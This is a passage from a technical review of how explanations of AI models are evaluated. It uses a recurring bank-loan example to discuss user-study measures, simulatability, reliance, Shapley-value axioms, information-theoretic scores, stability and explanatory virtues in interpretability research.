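More recent work uses the unasked questions to guide a language model as it writes an explanation. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Sovrano and Bacchelli, 2026) studies systems that search a programming textbook for passages and give them to a language model, which then answers a student's question. The usual search covers only the question itself. Any background the model adds to make the answer understandable therefore has to come from its training, and the reader can't check it against the book.

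Their method also searches for passages that answer up to five related questions. One question related to "What is dependency injection?" is "What is dependency in the context of classes?" They first tried fixed templates like those in DoX, but got too many ungrammatical or irrelevant questions. Only the "what" template consistently added anything meaningful. So they had a language model write questions from each paragraph of the textbook, and kept the "what" template as a supplement.

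This failure casts some doubt on DoX, which averages over all its templates. "Whose debt?" might make sense in Ben's case, but "Until when threshold?" hardly does. Clumsy wording may matter less in DoX because no one sees its questions, but a text's high similarity to a meaningless question is not evidence that the text explains something.

Sovrano and Bacchelli tested the method with 90 popular programming questions and six language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They measured *source adherence* instead of DoX. Source adherence is the share of clauses in an answer that closely match a clause in the textbook. With the usual search, median adherence ranged from 22% to 40% across models. The extra questions raised adherence by about a third on average, but the gain for GPT-4o was not significant, and the best model reached a median of only about 55%.

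Source adherence helps readers check an explanation, because they can look up a claim that comes from a textbook, but like DoX it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. When the researchers asked about an operator in the programming language Smalltalk, the search missed the textbook's brief reference to it. The smaller models relied only on the retrieved passages and wrongly answered that the operator doesn't exist, while the larger ones usually avoided the mistake by using information from their training.

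In a study, 165 participants rated the answers written with the extra questions and those from the usual search similarly for satisfaction, relevance and correctness. These ratings don't measure whether participants understood the programming concepts better.

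## Measures of what an explanation does to people

Researchers have to study people to find out whether an explanation helps them understand a system better. People's reactions matter most for the two remaining theories of explanation. John Holland and his co-authors, who studied how people learn from experience, held that an explanation repairs a person's mental model after a failed prediction. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that it makes the person's whole set of beliefs more coherent. The same letter could have these effects on Ben but not on another applicant who expected something different.

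### Repairing a mental model or connecting beliefs

Sovrano and colleagues note that a mental model is sometimes understood as a hierarchy of rules. If Ben's rule is that banks lend to people who owe little, a good explanation of why the bank refused him a loan would add the exception "unless they have no stable income".

To measure how well the explanation corrects misunderstandings, a researcher could ask a group that includes Ben to predict the bank's decisions on several applicants, show them where they were wrong, give them the explanation, and ask about new applicants. A second group would do the same without the explanation. The score would be how much further errors fell in Ben's group than in the second.

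To apply Sellars's theory, the researcher would instead ask people about many connected beliefs before and after the explanation, such as what the bank considers and whether debt affects the score. The researcher would then count how many of these beliefs contradict or support one another. Agreement among beliefs wouldn't be enough, because conspiracy theories can be coherent and Sellars's theory also involves confirming truths.

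The two measures could give different results. Suppose Dana, a loan officer, has noticed that the bank approves exactly the applicants with a stable income, so she predicts all eight decisions correctly. She has also heard that the bank considers debt, and she can't see how both can be true. The formula shows her how, because debt can change a score by 0.3 but never moves it across the threshold. She had no failed predictions for the formula to correct, but her beliefs now fit together better.

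A quiz about decisions would show no gain for Dana, and a questionnaire might show that she was pleased but not why. None of the surveyed measures separates the two effects. To do so, a researcher would need to know what each person predicted and believed before the explanation.

### Satisfaction, mental models and curiosity

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) present the best-developed set of instruments in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, which they revised in 2023. They propose that good, satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance with the system. They measure each step separately, so researchers can test whether one leads to the next.

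"Metrics for Explainable AI: Challenges and Prospects" defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. Users fill in a questionnaire about, for example, whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete, and helps them judge when to trust the system. A similar checklist lets independent researchers judge an explanation without using the system themselves.

The evidence for the questionnaire is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each item was essential for measuring satisfaction. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 depending on the group, and the recommended minimum they cite is 0.50. They then had eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was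 not significant at the usual 5% level.

The bad explanations contained false statements, but they were also sparse and included irrelevant details, so the volunteers may have noticed only the poor presentation. Because Ben's letter is short and clear but partly false, this test gives little reason to expect that the questionnaire would detect its false statements.

To study mental models, Hoffman and colleagues collect tasks from psychology and education. Several would suit the bank:

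| Task | What the participant does | A version for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predicts outputs and gives reasons | Say which of five applicants will get a loan, and why |
| Glitch detection | Looks for errors in an explanation | Find the false reason in Ben's letter |
| Diagramming | Draws the parts of the system and their relations | Connect income, debt and payment history to the score |
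| Nearest neighbour | Picks the account closest to their own belief | Choose between "income decides" and "debt decides" |
| Self-explanation | Describes the system in their own words | Explain a refusal to the next applicant |

The researcher can break a participant's answer into single claims and calculate how much they overlap with an expert's claims. For cruise control, the expert's account contains six claims, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. Hoffman and colleagues also name coherence as a mark of a good mental model, and Sellars's theory requires it, but this calculation doesn't measure it.

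They recommend using more than one task because different tasks can give different results. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams didn't predict the system's behaviour better. In another, people could control a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked.

Users fill in a separate checklist about curiosity when they ask for an explanation. One reason they can select is that the AI surprised them and they want to know what they missed. This is similar to the failed prediction that starts explanation in Holland's theory, so a researcher could use the answer to identify people whose mental models need repair.

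Hoffman and colleagues warn that explanations can also suppress curiosity, for example by overwhelming people with detail. If Ben stops asking questions, he may have understood the letter or given up.

### Causability and usability

The System Causability Scale, by Andreas Holzinger and colleagues, is a questionnaire about the overall quality of explanations. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) notes that they illustrated its use in medicine. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is

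causability = (sum of the ten ratings) / 50

Scores can therefore range from 0.2 to 1. Some of the statements cover whether the data included the relevant causal factors, whether the person could use the explanations with their existing knowledge, whether the explanations were consistent with each other, and whether they arrived promptly.

This mixture may be why Sovrano and colleagues list the scale under causal realism as well as under the theories of Holland and Sellars. But the scale adds the ratings together, so a high rating for promptness can make up for a missing cause. Ben also can't judge whether the letter includes every relevant factor unless he already knows the formula.

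Usability standards separate *effectiveness* (how accurately and completely people reach their goals), *efficiency* (the time and other resources they spend) and *satisfaction*. If loan officers use an explanans to look for wrongful refusals, a researcher can record the share they catch, the minutes they spend on each file, and how satisfied they are with the explanans. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes a study by Lage and colleagues that measured accuracy, response time and satisfaction. Satisfaction fell as explanations became more complex.

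Researchers often measure effectiveness and efficiency by people's opinions as well. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*. In the definitions they drew from these studies, effectiveness is how well people think the system performs, and efficiency is how much time or effort they think it saves. An officer could report that an explanans saved time even if it didn't.

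### Predicting the model's output

A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict what it will do with new inputs. The usual score is

simulation accuracy = (outputs predicted correctly) / (outputs tested)

A user told "income decides" correctly predicts all 8 of the bank's possible decisions. A user told "debt decides" predicts 4 of the 8, no better than a coin toss. The result depends on the test cases. If the only cases were Anna and an applicant with none of the three features, both users would get 2 out of 2. A perfect score, like the income rule's perfect fidelity, reflects only what the bank decides, not how it reaches those decisions.

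People can also pass this test without understanding the model. LIME displays the model's predicted probability, so participants who see a LIME explanation can often get the model's answer directly from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore tested people on inputs that hadn't been explained, or on altered versions of the explained inputs. They compared predictions before and after people saw explanations, required a prediction for every input, and balanced the cases so that people couldn't succeed by giving the true answer instead of the model's.

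They ran two kinds of test:

- In *forward simulation*, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, they saw an input, its output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

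The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about models that predicted whether film reviews were positive or whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

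| Method | Income data | Film reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the output) | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (a similar typical case) | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary (steps to a different output) | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

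Only the two results in bold were significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, one such result would be expected by chance even if none of the methods worked. The 95% intervals extend about 8 to 13 points on either side, so the study can't rule out useful effects for the other methods. The prototype method explains its own network, while LIME and Anchor explain a separate one, so the comparison is partly between networks.

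In one failure, participants couldn't tell what the model would do when the explanation's rule no longer applied. Anchor identified "bittersweet" as the word that made the model rate a review positive. The altered review said "teary" instead, so participants had to guess the model's rating. Similarly, someone who knows only that a stable income is enough for a loan can't say what happens to applicants without one.

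Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For the film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People rated the combined explanations among the best, though these explanations didn't clearly help them.

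Good controls don't make up for unsuitable participants. *InterroLang* (2023), which explains language models through dialogue, reports simulation accuracy for six people, four of whom wrote the paper.

### Simplified tasks and real decisions

A participant who has to predict a model's output must attend to the explanation, but a loan officer with many files to review can ignore it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this difference matters. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI explained each judgement with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

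In the simplified experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the realistic one, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 got recommendations with explanations, 19 got recommendations alone, and 18 got no help. The people who got explanations saw both kinds, each for half the meals.

| Result | Similar meals | Lists of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
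| Share who trusted this AI more when predicting its decisions | 58% | 42% |
| Share who trusted this AI more when judging meals themselves | 35% | 65% |
| Accuracy of their own judgements when the AI was right | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy of their own judgements when the AI was wrong | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Preferences reversed between the experiments. In the simplified task, accuracy was the same for both kinds of explanation (0.64), so it did not predict the difference in the realistic task. There, people trusted the lists more but corrected more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people who could skip them accepted the recommendation instead.

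The results in the realistic task show how people rely on advice, which a researcher can express as two rates:

over-reliance = (wrong recommendations accepted) / (wrong recommendations)

under-reliance = (right recommendations rejected) / (right recommendations)

Each question had only two answers, so the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance follow from the table. Over-reliance was 37% with similar meals and 52% with lists, while under-reliance was 22% with similar meals and 19% with lists. Overall accuracy doesn't show the difference in over-reliance, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions.

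The explanations were only modestly useful. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with the AI's recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people could have done just as well by always agreeing with it.

Attention may not account for the whole reversal, since the experiments also differed in whether people knew the true fat content. Each participant also saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. When they asked another 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, most preferred similar meals as explanations, as in the simplified task. Talking may have made these people examine explanations they would otherwise have skipped, in which case asking people to think aloud can change the result.

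*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with heatmaps, finds that the AI's accuracy strongly affected how well people did, while factors related to the explanation had surprisingly little impact. If the AI rarely makes mistakes, an explanation has few chances to help people catch them, so studies of reliance need to include enough cases where the AI's advice is wrong.

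A high trust score is therefore not a success in itself. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) holds that explanations should raise trust only where trust is justified. If Ben learns from the letter that the bank's formula is unsound, he should trust the formula less.

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes that developers state what action they expect an explanation to lead to, and check whether users take it. If the bank meant to help Ben qualify, this check would expose the fault in his letter, because he might spend a year repairing his payment history instead of doing something that would help. But a developer who had wrongly listed that repair as the intended action would count it as a success, so developers also need to check the intended action against the model.

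### What user studies usually measure

Mangold and colleagues found that few of the questionnaires in their review had been tested to see whether they measure what they claim to:

| What the questionnaire measures | Questionnaires | At least partly validated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 28 | 4 |
| Understandability of the system | 18 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Transparency | 7 | 0 |
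| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |

Only 26 of the 65 studies asked people how useful or satisfying they found the explanation. The rest evaluated the system as a whole, so people may have liked a helpful film recommender without reading its explanations. Mangold and colleagues recommend that every study include a measure of the explanation, along with validated questionnaires such as Hoffman's scales for satisfaction and trust.

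The review's sample makes some of these findings uncertain. The review searched for papers that mentioned trust, engagement or cognitive load, so trust may be less dominant in the field than in the sample. It also excluded papers that didn't report their measures clearly, which probably makes practice look better than it is. Its most recent studies are from 2023.

Some newer work has the same limits. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of fake product reviews and reports that those designed around users' mental models outperformed existing approaches. The study followed professional guidelines for checking its questionnaires, a practice the paper describes as still relatively rare in XAI. However, it measured the perceived quality of the explanations, not whether they accurately described the model.

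Perceived quality may be particularly easy to raise. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue from experiments with a chess assistant that most explanations raise satisfaction, whatever their quality or correctness. If so, a new method will nearly always produce higher satisfaction than no explanation. A fairer comparison would give a control group explanations that look similar but are empty or wrong, and credit the method only with its improvement over those.

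Asking people to rate an explanation on more qualities doesn't necessarily produce more information. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated 30 counterfactuals for satisfaction, trust, completeness, consistency and other qualities. Counterfactuals that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the others. The better ones may have been better in every respect, or people may have reported the same overall impression several times. If a rating of consistency mostly reflects general approval, it can't show whether someone's beliefs have become more coherent.

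### Language models in place of participants

Sovrano and colleagues criticize measures that rely on participants as expensive and hard to reproduce. One response is to use a language model in place of participants. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Marharyta Domnich and colleagues collected ratings of 30 counterfactuals from 206 people and trained language models to predict them. With three possible levels for each rating, the models were up to 85% accurate after training and up to 63% accurate without it.

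Models that predict satisfaction could help researchers discard poor counterfactuals before a study. But even a perfect model would predict only satisfaction, with all the weaknesses of the original ratings. Thirty counterfactuals is also a small sample, so the models might do worse on other subjects or kinds of explanans.

Researchers could also give simulation tests to language models. If a capable language model can't predict the bank's decisions from an explanans, the explanans may lack the necessary information. Success would be harder to interpret. The predictions may rely on training data about how banks usually lend, so researchers would need to run the same test without the explanans, as in Hase and Bansal's design. The language model may also combine details from the explanans that a person would forget or never read.

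The substitution is especially doubtful for Holland's theory. A researcher can tell a language model to act like an applicant who expects approval because he owes little, but must already know what Ben believes to do so, and researchers ask Ben partly to find that out.

### Agreement with human-marked evidence

Researchers can also measure plausibility without questioning anyone about a particular explanans, by comparing it with evidence that experts have marked, such as the outline of the horse. A common score is *intersection over union*:

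IoU = (features in both the marks and the explanans) / (features in either)

Suppose loan officers mark Ben's lack of a stable income and his flawed payment history as the grounds for refusal. The bank's letter cites exactly these two, so its IoU is 1. An explanation that correctly names only his income gets 1/2. The letter is false but scores higher because the officers' marks, like the outline of the horse, don't depend on the model.

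Placing this measure under Sellars's theory is an inference from the theory, made because an explanans that agrees with what people already believe about good evidence fits easily into the rest of their beliefs. Sovrano and colleagues do not make this assignment, and Sovrano and Vitali put two closely related heatmap measures under van Fraassen's theory.

Sellars's theory fits only partly, because agreement with one belief is weak evidence that the whole set is coherent, and an explanans that only repeats what someone already thought may add no coherence. Holland's theory fits even worse, because the most useful repair may be one that people didn't expect.

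This does the most harm when the model behaves badly. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a network that refuses applicants from poor postcodes whatever their finances. A true explanans that names the postcode gets 0, while a false one that names Ben's income gets 1/2. A bank that chose its explanation method by this score would pick the one that hid the discrimination.

People can be misled in the same way. Buçinca and colleagues cite experiments in *How do I fool you?*, where participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation also vary with the task and with people's cultural background, so one group's ratings may not represent another's expectations.

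Plausibility is still worth measuring. Once experts have marked a dataset, developers can reuse the marks to compare many methods repeatably and with little extra work. If independent tests show that a model relies on the marked evidence, an explanation that disagrees with the marks counts against the method that produced it, as happened with the artificial pictures of coloured shapes.

The score is also informative when tests of fidelity have already shown that the explanans is right. Low agreement then points to a problem with the model rather than the explanation. An auditor who knew that the network used postcodes would learn from the 0 that the bank was refusing people for a reason its own loan officers did not accept.

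## Measures based on axioms, information and explanatory virtues

Anna's attribution of 0.4, 0.15 and 0.15 comes from game theory, not from any of the five theories of explanation. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should divide what they earn together. He listed conditions that a division should meet and proved that only one division meets them all. Researchers later applied his result to models, treating the input features as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

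### Starting from conditions

Nobody knows the true attribution for a neural network, but people may agree on conditions (axioms) that any acceptable attribution must satisfy. Methods can then be judged against these axioms instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that whether a method satisfies an axiom is settled by proof, so the answer holds for every dataset.

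The calculation needs a *value function*, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in S are present, minus its output when none are. For Anna, let an absent feature be 0. The baseline is then an applicant with none of the three features, who scores 0.1. Shapley's conditions are:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness (or efficiency) | The attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output |
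| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every combination of other features get the same attribution |
| Dummy | A feature that adds nothing to any combination gets 0 |
| Additivity | If the output is the sum of two parts, a feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the parts |

Anna's values follow directly. Above the baseline, her score is the sum of 0.4·I and 0.3·max(D, H). In the first part debt and history are dummies, so income gets the whole 0.4. In the second part income is the dummy, and symmetry gives debt and history 0.15 each. The three values add up to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The general formula gives the same result:

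φᵢ = average, over all orders of the features, of v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)

Low debt adds 0.3 in the three orders where it comes before the clean history and nothing in the other three.

Without additivity, an equal split of 0.23 each would satisfy the other three conditions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Additivity suits the bank's formula, which adds two parts. But if a model multiplies independent features whose averages are zero, and the baseline is the average output, every feature gets an equal share, even if one value is far larger than the rest.

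*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a different list of conditions to support integrated gradients. Suppose a model outputs x²y, both inputs are 1, and the baseline is 0. Integrated gradients give x two thirds of the output and y one third, while Shapley values give them half each. Both sets of attributions add up to the full output. They differ because Shapley values are calculated only from the outputs with each feature present or absent, so they don't reflect that the output rises more steeply with x.

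One condition on the 2017 list, *implementation invariance*, requires two networks to get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends this condition by arguing that attributions might otherwise carry information about a network's architecture. Craver would want that information, because he wants to see the mechanism. An attribution that meets this condition can't distinguish the bank's formula from the small network with units A and B, although an interchange intervention can. A list of axioms can therefore favor one theory of explanation over another without mentioning either.

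### Two answers about Anna's low debt

Deleting only Anna's low debt leaves her score at 0.8, so its effect in a deletion test is 0, while its Shapley value is 0.15. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The deletion test shows what would happen to Anna's score if she ran up debts and nothing else changed. The Shapley value is low debt's share of the 0.7 difference between her score and that of an applicant with none of her favourable features. Anna needs the first number if she is thinking of borrowing, and the second is more useful to an auditor who wants to know which features the formula rewards.

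Changing the baseline changes the question again:

| Anna compared with | Difference in score | Income | Low debt | Clean history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of the features (0.1) | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Carla, who has only a clean history (0.4) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| The average of all eight possible applicants (0.525) | 0.275 | 0.20 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |

All three rows satisfy Shapley's conditions, so the values look like answers to van Fraassen's kind of question. Kumar and colleagues consider reading them as answers to "why this output rather than the average one?" but object that the average may not be an output anyone would expect. In the loan model, for example, the average is 0.525, a score no applicant can get.

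### Completeness error

Completeness is easy to turn into a measure:

completeness error = |sum of the attributions − (output − baseline output)|

Anna's attribution has an error of 0. Attributions of 100, 2 and 1, which scored the same as hers on the deletion test, have an error of 102.3. But an attribution that gives the whole 0.7 to her clean history also has an error of 0, because the measure checks only the total, not how the method divided it.

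Programs approximate integrated gradients by adding up gradients at a limited number of points, and the error shows whether they used enough. The error is less useful for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations. KernelSHAP forces its estimates to add up to the right total, so the error is 0 even when the individual values are inaccurate.

Infidelity, the squared-error measure from the four-feature example, generalises the completeness error. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines it for any choice of changes to the input. It equals the squared completeness error when the only change is to a fixed baseline. If the evaluator instead removes each of the seven possible groups of Anna's features in turn, her attribution has an infidelity of 0.013. No three attribution values could reduce this to 0,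 because debt and history can replace each other.

The evaluator's choice of changes also affects which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest infidelity for very small changes to one feature, and that Shapley values have the lowest for a certain weighting of feature groups. In their test, 16 people had to work out whether a network relied on a picture or on the caption beside it. People were right 88% of the time with an explanation built to minimise infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with three other methods. However, the researchers had computed infidelity by removing exactly those two parts, which nobody could do for an ordinary photograph without already knowing what to look for.

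### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Ben's case is harder to explain with Shapley values than Anna's. Against the all-zero baseline, his low debt gets 0.3 and every other feature gets 0. This attribution meets every condition but doesn't show that he would need a stable income. Kumar and colleagues point out more generally that Shapley values don't show people what to change.

When Ben is compared with the average applicant, his lack of a stable income gets −0.20, his low debt 0.11 and his flawed payment history −0.04. Income now appears in the explanation, but some of the blame also goes to his payment history, which the bank's letter falsely gave as the reason.

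*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases are possible even when Shapley values are computed exactly. Roughly, a feature is irrelevant to an output if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. Ben's income and debt together guarantee his 0.4, so his history is irrelevant. The paper shows that irrelevant features can get nonzero Shapley values, relevant ones can get 0, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

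*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the obvious reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, partly because earlier researchers had justified Shapley values by claiming that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets 0. But the dummy condition gives 0 only to a feature that adds nothing to *any* combination, and payment history does matter for applicants with high debts, who are part of the average. So the calculation is sound, and the mistake is to read −0.04 as one of the reasons for Ben's refusal, which readers of an attribution are very likely to do.

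Correlated features create a further problem. Suppose again that everyone with a stable income, and nobody else, has a payroll account, which the formula ignores. To compute v, an evaluator has to fill in absent features. If the evaluator does this without regard to the other features, Anna's income gets 0.2 and her account gets 0, measured against the average applicant. But this method creates impossible inputs, and Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that such inputs can be used to make a discriminatory model look fair. If the evaluator uses only values that fit the other features, income and the account get 0.1 each, so adding a duplicate feature to the list halves the original's apparent weight. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could differ for this reason alone.

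### Entropy and mutual information

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure the complexity of an attribution with a quantity from information theory. They divide the size of each attribution, ignoring its sign, by the total to get a fraction pᵢ, and compute

entropy = −(sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Anna's fractions are 0.57, 0.21 and 0.21, so their entropy is 0.98 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An equal split over three features would give the maximum, ln 3 or 1.10 nats, and an attribution to only one feature would give 0. Her attribution is as spread out as an equal split over 2.7 features.

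Low entropy captures one sense of brevity, that a reader can attend to a few features and ignore the rest. The score depends on how someone divides up the features, since merging debt and history into "careful with credit" lowers Anna's entropy to 0.68. Entropy also doesn't measure whether an attribution is true. Attributing everything to Anna's clean history scores a perfect 0, while a true attribution for a model that weighs three features equally gets the worst possible score.

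*Mutual information* concerns informativeness instead. It is the amount by which knowing the explanans reduces uncertainty about the output:

mutual information = H(output) − H(output, given the explanans)

H is the same entropy formula, now applied to actual probabilities. If all eight applicants are equally likely, the bank's decision has an entropy of 0.69 nats. An explanans that reports whether the applicant has a stable income removes all of it, and one that reports only payment history removes none. The score has an entropy of 1.26 nats, of which income again removes 0.69. Describing a complete application takes 2.08 nats, so the report on income is a third as long but just as informative about the decision.

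But if the bank printed approvals on green paper and refusals on white, the paper's colour and the payroll account would each have as much mutual information with the decision as income does. The theory of explanation closest to mutual information is Salmon's statistical-relevance account, which concerns probabilities rather than causes. Researchers who hold a causal theory will want to know more than whether the explanans predicts the output.

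### Stability

Many researchers also want similar inputs to get similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues measure this by

max-sensitivity = largest distance between the attributions for x and for y, over all inputs y within a distance r of x

A lower score is better. In practice, a program tests a random sample of nearby inputs, so it may miss the worst one. Bhatt and colleagues compare x only with nearby data points that get the same output.

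The loan model has a counterexample even to their version, which sounds safer. If Anna had high debts, she would still score 0.8, but her Shapley values against the all-zero baseline would change from 0.4, 0.15 and 0.15 to 0.4, 0 and 0.3, a distance of 0.21. The attribution should change, because only her clean history would now add the 0.3 that either feature could have added before.

None of the five theories requires stability as such. Salmon's requires the explanation to change whenever the causes do. Holland's and Sellars's theories give an indirect reason for stability, since people may struggle to form a mental model or a coherent set of beliefs if near-identical applicants get different reasons, even when those reasons are true. Bhatt and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton for the idea that explanations should vary in proportion to changes in the system being explained.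 This supports matching explanations to the model, so if the model is unstable, its explanations should be too.

Yeh and colleagues have a better argument for treating excess sensitivity as a sign of error. They prove that if an attribution is much more sensitive than the model itself, its infidelity must be high for some nearby input. They also acknowledge the sensitivity measure's main weakness, that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score.

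They tested whether averaging attributions over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, lowers both sensitivity and infidelity. Low is good in every column:

| Method | Digits: max-sensitivity | Digits: infidelity | ImageNet: max-sensitivity | ImageNet: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
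| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Method built to minimise this infidelity | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

For handwritten digits, smoothing improved both scores. For ImageNet photographs, it halved sensitivity but barely changed infidelity. The last method had by far the lowest infidelity on the photographs, as its design guarantees, but it also had the highest sensitivity, making it the least stable.

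### Virtues of explanations of network internals

Two research teams proposed contradictory mechanisms for how a network performs the same algorithmic task, though each explanation appeared valid. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case to argue that mechanistic interpretability needs criteria for choosing between explanations.

The paper first requires a valid explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a chain of causes step by step, and make testable predictions. It then compares valid explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true. The virtues come from Bayesian accounts of evidence, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between scientific theories, the physicist David Deutsch's requirement that explanations be hard to vary, and Hempel's requirement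 that they include general laws. The definitions in the table are the paper's, and the last column is this report's assessment of how usable they are.

| Virtue | Account | Definition | Is there a working measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Bayesian, Kuhnian | Probability that the explanation gives to the data used to build it | Yes, or a success rate in its place |
| Fruitfulness | Kuhnian | The same for new data | Yes, with data held back |
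| Precision | Bayesian | Expected log-probability of the data if the explanation is true | Only if the explanation gives probabilities |
| Unification | Bayesian, Kuhnian | How much better it predicts observations jointly than one by one | Only if it gives probabilities |
| Prior | Bayesian | Probability given background knowledge | No, somebody has to estimate it |
| Consistency | Kuhnian | Absence of contradictions | A yes-or-no check |
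| Simplicity | Kuhnian | Number of entities, length of description, or length of the shortest program | Partly; the shortest program is not computable in general |
| Falsifiability | Deutschian | Testable predictions | A yes-or-no judgement |
| Being hard to vary | Deutschian | No small edit improves log-accuracy minus complexity | Only after a choice of complexity measure |
| Nomologicity | Nomological | Appeal to general laws | No formula |

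Checking whether an explanation is hard to vary reveals a fault in Ben's letter that several other measures missed. Read as a rule, the letter says that the bank refuses applicants who have both no stable income and a flawed history. Removing the condition about history makes the rule shorter and raises the number of decisions it gets right from six to eight, so the original was easy to improve. The income rule has no condition that can be removed to improve it.

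Used alone, the unification measure can favor a less accurate theory. The bank's formula scores 0 because it gives every applicant's decision with certainty, so predicting the decisions jointly gains nothing. A theory that the bank tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to approve everybody or nobody is less accurate, but if two applicants get loans on the same day, it scores 0.69 nats on the corresponding measure for observed data, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call co-explanation.

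Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four methods by grading them on the virtues by judgement, on a three-level scale, rather than computing the virtues. Explanations by circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification and general laws, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time. The method they find most promising, Compact Proofs, turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model performs at least at a certain level. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee with less computation. For example, one could prove that the income rule matches the bank's decisions by checking all eight applicants, but understanding the formula reduces this to two checks: a stable income alone brings the score to 0.5, and everything else together brings it only to 0.4. Compact Proofs measures accuracy and simplicity together, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees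 for much larger networks.

In the five-theory scheme, Sovrano and colleagues assign each measure to the theory that best supports it, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge a single explanation by several accounts at once. To qualify, an explanation must fit the causal theories of Salmon and Woodward. Using general laws, as in Hempel's account, which the five-theory scheme omits, is an optional merit. None of the virtues concerns the question somebody asked or what the listener already believes, so the theories of Achinstein, Holland and Sellars have almost no counterpart. The closest is a kind of fruitfulness that covers practical use, such as helping engineers remove something a model has learned.

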